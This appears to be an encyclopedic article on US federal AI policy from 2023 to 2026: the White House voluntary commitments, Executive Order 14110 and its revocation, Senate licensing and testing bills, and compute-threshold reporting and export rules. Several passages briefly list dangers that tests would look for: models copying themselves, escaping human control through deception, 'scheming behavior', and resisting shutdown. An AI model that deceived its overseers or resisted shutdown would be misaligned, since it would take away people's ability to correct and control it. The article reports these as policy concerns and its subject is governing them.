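# The 2025 US federal turn from AI risk regulation to deregulation, and what became of frontier AI licensing

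## What federal AI risk policy consisted of before 2025

In 2025 the US federal government moved from regulating the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to removing rules on it. President Joe Biden's administration had collected safety promises from leading AI companies in July 2023. On 30 October 2023 Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which set up a government-wide AI programme. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and his administration built its own AI policy around growth and competition with China. By June 2026, though, Trump had signed an order asking companies to let the government examine frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release.

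Much of the argument about this turn concerns licensing, a legal requirement that developers get government permission before they train, release or export a model. The United States had never required a licence to train or release an AI model. The policies Trump abolished in 2025 were weaker tools that Biden's officials had used.

### From promises to licences

Those tools differ mainly in what the government can do when a developer refuses to cooperate. From weakest to strongest:

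| Tool | How it works | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments | A company publicly promises to test, secure or label its models | Officials can complain in public; the promise carries no penalty |
| Guidance to agencies | The White House tells departments how to buy and use AI, and standards bodies publish recommended practice | Agencies can buy from someone else; the company can go on selling to everyone but them |
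| Government testing by agreement | A company lets government scientists examine a model | No test takes place, and the company may release the model anyway |
| Mandatory reporting | A company has a legal duty to tell the government about a model or its tests | The government can seek whatever penalties the underlying statute allows; it cannot stop the model |
| Licensing | A company needs permission before it trains, releases or exports a model | The government withholds permission, and going ahead breaks the law |

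*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) described a similar series of increasingly strict measures, with one more step just below licensing. At that step, a supervisory authority enforces binding safety standards after a violation by naming offenders, fining them and, in serious cases, shutting them out of the market. Licensing requires a check beforehand. Congress never created such a supervisory authority for frontier models.

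Anderljung and colleagues identified two points at which a government might require a licence. A deployment licence would work roughly like drug approval, with the developer showing that a finished model meets set safety standards before selling it widely. A development licence would apply before a training run, and could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment. The argument for the earlier check is that a model can do damage before anyone sells it, because thieves can steal it, staff can leak it, or the developer may use it internally for months. Precedents include the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the federal programme that registers and inspects people who hold dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, and thought that imposing them on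 the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

Other scholars doubted that the government could run such a system. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examined four main American proposals (licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing) and found that all of them lacked an obvious agency to take charge and a technical consensus on what a safe model is. According to Stanford HAI's brief on that article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing before release, which would take months if not years to set up, and it might entrench the few companies able to afford compliance.

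Guha and colleagues also questioned whether a licence would hit the right target. One much-reported exercise had students use chatbots to look for pandemic pathogens, and Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia turned up substantially similar pointers. Controls on laboratories and raw materials might then do more good than controls on models. (That comparison involved the chatbots of 2023 and is no guide to later ones.)

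People who want licensing see legal obstacles too. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which favours restricting the release of dangerous models, describes the lawsuits that a licensing law would invite under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. Licensing therefore needed an act of Congress, an agency, tests that scientists had yet to develop, and a good chance of surviving in court. Biden's officials began instead with promises from AI companies, which required only a meeting at the White House.

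### The company commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight pledges. In the first, which matters most for dangerous capabilities, they agreed to "red-team" their major new models, or have testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do, and to involve outside experts. The testers were to look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, and whether a model could copy itself.

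The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. They pledged to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on each significant new model. The last two pledges, to research societal risks and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change, were less concrete.

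*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the full text of the pledges, contains no promise to withhold a model that does badly in testing or to show a model to the government before release. Pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Those pledges therefore covered no model that the public could use on the day of signing.

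Eight more companies joined in September 2023, under revised wording that compared each new model with the same company's previous best, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. It divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, the last to sign, lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

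Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had chosen to publish, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have reasonable grounds for not disclosing how they protect their model weights. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the pledges, so outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping a safeguard secret or did not have one.

Biden's officials called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations were in force when Biden left office. The pledges have outlasted the executive order that followed them, because revoking it did not undo them, as Wang and colleagues point out.

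### What Executive Order 14110 contained

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of it is a list of assignments, each with a named official, a task and a deadline in days. Section 2 lays down eight principles, and sections 4 to 11 cover them in turn: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Much of the order has nothing to do with dangerous models. For example, Biden told the State Department to speed up visas for AI specialists and agencies across the government to hire and train staff. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying primarily to the government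 and not to the private sector, which is accurate for most of the text.

Section 4 of the order contains the risk policy, much of which is guidance. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which developers were free to ignore. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for checking whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up inside NIST soon after Biden signed the order, tested models by agreement with developers.

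Section 4.2 went further and put a duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models". The term covered large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The definition included models that had safeguards against misuse.

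Companies developing such models above a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it, who held the model weights and how securely, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

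These requirements did not amount to a licence, because section 4.2 set no score that a model had to reach, imposed no waiting period and gave no official the power to object. A developer could have reported that its model had helped testers design a pathogen, released the model the next day and still complied with section 4.2.

Two other passages in section 4 pointed towards stricter regulation. In one, Biden told officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In the other, he asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These recommendations could have included a licence. But the first passage applied to infrastructure rather than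 frontier developers, and the second was only a request for advice. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether the drafters were preparing for licensing or just keeping their options open.

### How an executive order binds and how it lapses

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the executive branch. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards, 2021), an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. In practice, a president needs authority from a statute to impose a new duty on private companies by executive order. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

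Biden's lawyers therefore based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. They based the cloud rules on a separate law on economic powers in national emergencies. They had no comparable law for licensing, because Congress had not created a licence to train or release AI models. The order's definition of "agency" also excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, and Biden could only encourage them to act.

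An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone revokes it. A new president can revoke it at once, without approval from Congress or the courts. Richards gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can end such a cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, but it never did so for Biden's AI order.

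How hard a policy is to undo also depends on its form, as Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* pointed out about an earlier change of president. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but removing a finished agency rule normally takes a new round of rulemaking. In January 2025 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule on AI reporting but not finished it. Trump revoked the Biden order in section 2(ggg) of a longer order of revocations, according to the note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the Biden order. Three days later, in the order printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review all of those actions.

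### Chronology of the turn

- July 2024: The Republican Party adopts a platform that promises to repeal Executive Order 14110.
- September 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, proposes a rule for regular AI reporting.
- 5 November 2024: Trump wins the presidential election.
- 13 January 2025: BIS issues a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips and the weights of some powerful models.
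- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance tells the Paris AI summit that he has come to discuss opportunity, not safety.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the January export rule.
- June 2025: Commerce renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
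- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House publishes recommendations to Congress for a national AI law.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to frontier models before release.
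- Summer 2026: The administration completes the framework for that access, as CBS News reports in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14434, which has agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

It is unclear whether frontier AI licensing had already failed when Trump took office or whether the change of administration ended it. If Congress and the agencies had abandoned the idea by the end of 2024, revoking Biden's order removed little more than a reporting duty. If officials would eventually have built a licence on that duty, the revocation ended more than the text of the order suggests. The events of 2026 make both views harder to defend. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that the June order asks companies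 to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. Companies may formally decline, but critics call the arrangement "de facto licensing" because they believe companies cannot refuse in practice.

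## Licensing proposals in Washington from 2023 to 2025 and how far each got

Between September 2023 and September 2025, two bipartisan groups of senators published four plans that would have required a government check before a developer released a frontier model. No committee voted on any of them. The first two plans were outlines for future legislation, and both explicitly called for a licence. The other two were bills, and neither created a licence. The December 2024 bill would have given an official the power to block a release. The September 2025 bill would have required government testing without giving anyone that power.

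| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Models covered | What the developer would have to do | Progress in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | A new independent body | Sophisticated general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses | Register, and keep up programmes for testing and managing risk | Never became a bill |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Undecided, with four options | General-purpose or weapons-relevant models above 10²⁶ operations | Show enough safeguards against four extreme risks | Became a bill, without the licence |
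| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | A new office in the Commerce Department | Much the same, if available to US users | Run a government-designed test and submit the results | Lapsed two weeks after introduction |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | The Energy Department | Every model above 10²⁶ operations | Join a testing programme and hand over material on request | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee; no vote |

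The senators took the training compute figure of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's executive order, where it determined which developers had to report to the government.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the subcommittee that he supported licensing, a position he later reversed. On 8 September 2023 the two senators announced a framework for an AI law, which Blumenthal's office published as a short outline.

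Under its first heading, it proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Companies would register with the body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and share enforcement with state attorneys general. The body's staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to stop the industry from capturing the regulator.

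This was closer to licensing a company than a model. The senators required a developer to have a testing programme but set no result a model had to achieve, so a company might have met the condition whatever its tests found. They also did not specify whether a developer needed the licence before training a model or before releasing it. A bill would have had to settle both questions, because the answers would determine whether the regulator could stop a dangerous model or only discipline a careless company.

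The criteria for which models needed a license were also loose. The framework covered "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Many companies far from the frontier sell facial recognition, so the new body would probably have spent much of its time on systems unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Besides licensing, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, and Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. They also called for export controls against China and Russia, labels on AI-generated fakes, and a right to human review of important automated decisions.

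Blumenthal called the framework a milestone and hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). No licensing bill followed, and when the two senators introduced a bill on frontier models two years later, it deferred licensing to a later stage.

### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

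The next proposal was much narrower. On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (both Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) wrote to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues who ran an AI working group with him. Their letter (Office of Senator Reed, 2024) dealt only with the dangers of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The senators acknowledged worries about disinformation, bias and jobs but left them to other legislation.

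They proposed checks at three stages. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify the oversight body before starting to train a frontier model, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. Before release, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four dangers.

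This was what Anderljung and colleagues call a deployment licence, so nobody would have needed permission to train a model. The proposal relied on security standards to address the theft of unreleased models.

The licence came in tiers. A low-risk model could get a licence for open-source release, letting anyone download it. A riskier one might get a licence only for vetted customers or limited public use. A regulator could therefore have let a company sell access to a model but not publish its weights, which the company cannot take back once others have copies. None of the other three proposals had a similar intermediate option.

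The senators cited warnings from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, along with early studies of chatbots and weapons. They acknowledged that a determined person, particularly one with training, could already find much of the dangerous information online. In one study they cited, a chatbot produced instructions for a radioactive "dirty bomb", and the study's author had said the same about the chatbot's initial answers. The senators worried that one tool would gather such information for people with no expertise.

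Guha and colleagues had made the same objection with their Wikipedia comparison. The senators' framework partly avoided it because it applied only to more powerful models "developed in the future". But that meant persuading Congress to build a licensing system before anyone had shown a model that needed one, which is difficult.

The letter left open who would issue the licences. It listed four candidates, which lends some support to Guha and colleagues' complaint that no agency was the obvious choice. The first was an interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies. The second was the Commerce Department, because it already had NIST and the export-control office. The third was the Energy Department, because it had supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience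 with nuclear secrets. The fourth was a new agency, on the argument that the risks fitted no existing one.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The four senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned their framework into a bill on 19 December 2024. Senator Hassan's office, in its announcement *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, presented it as the first legislation devoted exclusively to the extreme national security risks of advanced models. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced in the US Senate as S. 5616, settled who would be in charge by directing Commerce to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office led by a Senate-confirmed official.

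A model fell under the bill if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if people in the United States could use it, and if it was either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear materials or hacking. For such a model, the route to release went as follows:

1. The office designs a test of whether a model makes chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats more likely. It may not require tests for anything else.
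2. The developer runs the test on its own model, then sends the office the results and a written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The head of the office may open a review and ask for more material. The review has to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice.
4. If the head of the office decides that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risk, he or she may prohibit the release, and has to explain why.
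5. The developer may ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each of these can take up to 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

The test would have measured risk against a baseline of what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. Information that anyone could find online would not have counted against a model, which addressed the Wikipedia objection more directly than the April letter had. The baseline would also have included help from smaller or older AI systems, so as those systems improved, a new model could have given more help before it counted as adding risk.

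The word "license" does not appear in S. 5616. A license applicant has to wait for an answer, but under the bill a developer that had submitted its results and heard no objection could release its model, and the office could choose not to review the model at all. The text did not expressly forbid a release during a review, although Commerce could have closed that gap through regulations on timing.

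The distinction would have mattered very little to a developer whose model failed the review. The government could have blocked the release and imprisoned people who ignored the block, powers far beyond anything in Biden's executive order. It makes sense to call the bill a veto over releases, much closer to licensing than to reporting. It shared the usual weakness of deployment rules in not covering internal use, because "deploy" meant giving access to someone outside the company.

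The sponsors dropped the April framework's tiers and its duty to notify the government before training, but they added much of what critics of licensing said was missing. They authorised $50 million, required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. They left the hardest technical problem, developing a reliable test for dangerous capabilities, to the office, with a deadline of one year.

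The bill died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate at the same time. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page in a science-policy tracker, records the introduction on 19 December and no later action, and AGORA lists the bill as defunct. The sponsors can hardly have expected a vote in two weeks over Christmas. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the bill "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. That seems a fair description of its purpose.

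### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In the next Congress, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. Trump, a Republican like Hawley, had then been back in office for eight months. FedScoop contrasted the bill with Trump's move away from Biden's safety-centred approach.

The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to create a testing programme for advanced AI. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over the model's code, training data, weights and design details. Developers that did not comply would be barred from releasing their models. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

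The department would look for a wider range of dangers than Romney's group had covered. These included foreign enemies turning a model into a weapon and threats to power grids and other infrastructure. The department would also look for "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives the people who run it, and loss of control, in which it pursues goals they did not intend or resists being shut down. The list extended to damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, though it is not obvious how a laboratory would test a model for these effects.

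After the tests, the developer would receive a formal report on the risks. S. 2938 would not have created a licence, because it set no pass mark and gave the department no power to block a model that did badly. A developer that had cooperated could lawfully release its model even after learning that the model had tried to deceive its testers.

In practice, the requirement to take part could have come close to a licence. The senators did not define what taking part involved or set a deadline for the Energy Department to finish its tests. A developer still waiting for a report, or facing repeated requests for data, might not have known whether it could release its model. The government's leverage would have depended on how the department ran the programme.

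Licensing appears later in the bill, which would give the department 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to recommend "licensing requirements", standards and certification procedures. The department would also have to develop options, including nationalisation, for handling artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. Blumenthal and Hawley had in effect split their 2023 proposal in two, with compulsory testing first and licensing once there were results to base it on. This was a sensible answer to the complaint that nobody knew how to test a model for safety, and it meant they didn't have to win the argument for licensing straight away.

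The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists that referral as the latest action. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who sits on the committee and chairs one of its subcommittees, became a cosponsor. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

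### What congressional leaders and Biden's officials recommended instead

While these senators were drafting, the people who controlled the agenda were choosing other approaches. The Senate working group that had received the April 2024 letter published its own plan on 15 May. The group consisted of the Democrats Schumer and Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. It had held nine private forums with more than 150 experts, including one on national security and another on guarding against AI risks, so its members had heard the case for strict rules.

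The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave priority to funding. It endorsed federal spending of at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development, and asked for funds for testing at NIST and the AI Safety Institute. On regulation, the group's four senators started from existing consumer-protection and civil-rights law. They asked committees to look for gaps in it and, where necessary, place "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI", such as transparency or testing. Such a rule would apply, for instance, to a bank using AI to judge loan applications, but not to the company that trained the underlying model.

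The chapter on AI risks encouraged committees to work out in what circumstances the law should require an evaluation before a model's release. But the working group did not answer that question or propose an agency to carry out the evaluations. *U.S. Senate AI Working Group Releases Roadmap*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found minimal calls for explicit guardrails in the document's 31 pages. In *The Road to Regulating AI*, Frazier (2024) noted that critics objected to the roadmap's focus on innovation and its lack of detail.

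The Commerce Department reached a similar position on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Biden's executive order had asked for a study of them, and in July 2024 Commerce's telecommunications agency published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting such models at that time, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

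The case for a check before release is strongest for models with open weights, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Romney's group had wanted a regulator to decide which models were safe enough to publish. Three months later, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting any open models for now, but left open the possibility of doing so later.

Biden addressed frontier models again on 24 October 2024 in a National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers for testing models before and after release. The institute had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The National Security Agency was to examine models for hacking ability, and the Energy Department for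 nuclear and radiological risks.

Developers took part in this testing voluntarily. If government testers found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would pass the findings to the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. A presidential memorandum could not have created a licence, for the same reason that an executive order could not. Biden never asked Congress for one, though he could have done so when he issued the memorandum, a year after his executive order and with the Safety Institute running.

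It is unclear whether Trump formally rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI or simply issued new instructions over it. On his first day back in office, he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. On 5 June 2026 he issued his own AI directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the directive tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and requires the AI they adopt to be reliable and controllable. It also tells several agencies to work with industry on security, which could include joint testing. The Congressional Research Service does not mention the 2024 memorandum. Both memoranda provide for voluntary cooperation with companies.

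The House of Representatives published its contribution on 17 December 2024, two days before Romney's group introduced its bill. A task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, under Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, recommended that Congress proceed in small steps and let existing agencies regulate AI in their own sectors. On open models it found limited evidence for restrictions, much as Commerce had. The task force did not recommend a licence for frontier models. (Both leaders have since moved towards stronger measures. By September 2026, Solender reported, Obernolte was promoting a broad AI regulation bill and Lieu a compulsory "kill switch".)

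### Whether licensing was dead by the end of 2024

Evidence from Biden's term suggests that licensing had very little chance of becoming law. Congress enacted no licensing law, and the White House never requested one. The Senate's working group, the House task force and the Commerce Department could each have recommended a licence, but all recommended something else. Democrats controlled the White House and the Senate in 2023 and 2024, so Trump's return cannot explain why licensing did not advance in those years.

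The absence of a committee vote is weak evidence that Congress rejected licensing, however. Blumenthal and Hawley never gave a committee a licensing bill to vote on, and S. 5616 lapsed two weeks after it was introduced. Congress also passes very few AI bills. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of bills updated in August 2026, lists one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual images published without consent. Supporters may also continue to back a proposal that has stalled in Congress for years.

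The two bills are the main evidence that these supporters had not given up. Two Republicans backed S. 5616 six weeks after Trump won the election on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Hawley sponsored S. 2938 when the administration was already removing AI rules. Both bills are hard to explain if licensing was purely a project of the Biden years.

Romney's group of senators asked for a licence in April 2024, but by December it was asking for a veto instead. By September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley were asking for compulsory tests and a report that would recommend licensing later. Romney's group may have softened its plan because Republicans were about to take over the Senate, or because a review with a deadline was easier to defend than a permit, and the bill's text is consistent with either explanation.

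By the end of 2024, before Trump took office, the senators' own drafts no longer included a strict licence, which requires a developer to wait for permission, but the idea that the government should be able to stop a particular release remained. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

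## Federal rules tied to training compute: reporting and export licences

While senators drafted licensing plans that never reached a vote, Biden's Commerce Department used existing laws to regulate frontier developers. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), worked on two main rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The first would have made developers report regularly on these models, as section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required. The second, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have made them get a licence before sending the models' weights abroad. BIS carried out a compulsory survey but never finished the reporting rule, and Trump's officials dropped the export rule two days before companies had to comply.

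### The legal basis for reporting

Biden's lawyers based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Barack Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and BIS used it to survey industries that supply the military.

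When BIS proposed the reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it explained how safety tests on commercial chatbots relate to military production. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and satellites already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies are building advanced models and whether military suppliers will be able to get them. A model inside a weapon has to be reliable and hard to hack, so the government also needs test results and security details. Enemies might also use the same models to develop weapons, and the defence industry has to prepare for that.

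This argument is weaker for the safety questions. Industrial surveys ordinarily count companies and computers, but asking whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon is closer to regulating product safety. BIS tied that question to the Act by saying the answers would show whether the defence industry needed investment or better safeguards.

### What the thresholds meant

Biden's order set three thresholds, which Commerce was supposed to update as technology advanced.

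| What the developer or owner had to report | Threshold | Rough scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training | A thousandth of the general threshold |
| A computing cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second at its theoretical maximum | About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips |

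An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, and the proposed rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two. The figures in the first row use a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token of training data. A parameter is an adjustable number in the model, and a token is a word or piece of a word.

The cluster threshold matches the one for general models. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in:

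10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of that maximum, the same training run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so anyone with a reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster a tenth as fast would need about 290 days at the same percentage. The developer would still have had to report the model, although the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

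The number of chips in the table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly used for training. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and BIS did not specify which precision to use, so 50,000 chips might have been enough to reach the threshold. To be covered by Biden's order, a cluster also had to be in a single data centre and have network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS proposed raising that speed to 300 and dropping the single-site condition, which could have brought in clusters spread across several buildings.

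In September 2024 BIS believed that the model threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds. The duty therefore applied mainly to the next generation of models. xAI's Grok 3, one of the first models that outside researchers estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order.

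The lower threshold for biology covered models that learn from DNA or protein sequences. These are usually much smaller than chatbots, but they might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold could perform 10²³ operations in 17 minutes at full speed, so a university or small company could cross the biology threshold with far less hardware. BIS left the biology models out of its proposed rule and said it would cover them in a separate survey.

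### One survey and an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. According to the proposed rule, the survey collected the kinds of information called for in section 4.2.

The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm the national defence, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies disclosed or whether it changed any decision. But the survey shows that the government used the reporting power before Trump revoked the order.

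The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have made reporting routine:

1. Every quarter, a company emails BIS if it has carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or plans to do either in the next six months.
2. BIS sends the company detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
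4. A company that has reported once goes on filing every quarter. It can stop after seven quarters in a row with nothing to report.

BIS would have learned about many training runs before they started, but it could not have delayed them. Wilfully refusing to report is a crime under the Defense Production Act, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would have been negligible for a company able to afford such a model, though the prison term might have worried its executives.

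BIS took comments on its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), until 11 October 2024 and never issued a final rule. A tracker of federal regulations still listed the rule as a proposal in February 2026.

A related proposal on cloud computing also remained unfinished when Biden left office. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump had signed an order telling Commerce to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule combining the two. It would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, make foreign resellers do the same, and tell Commerce when a customer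 trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

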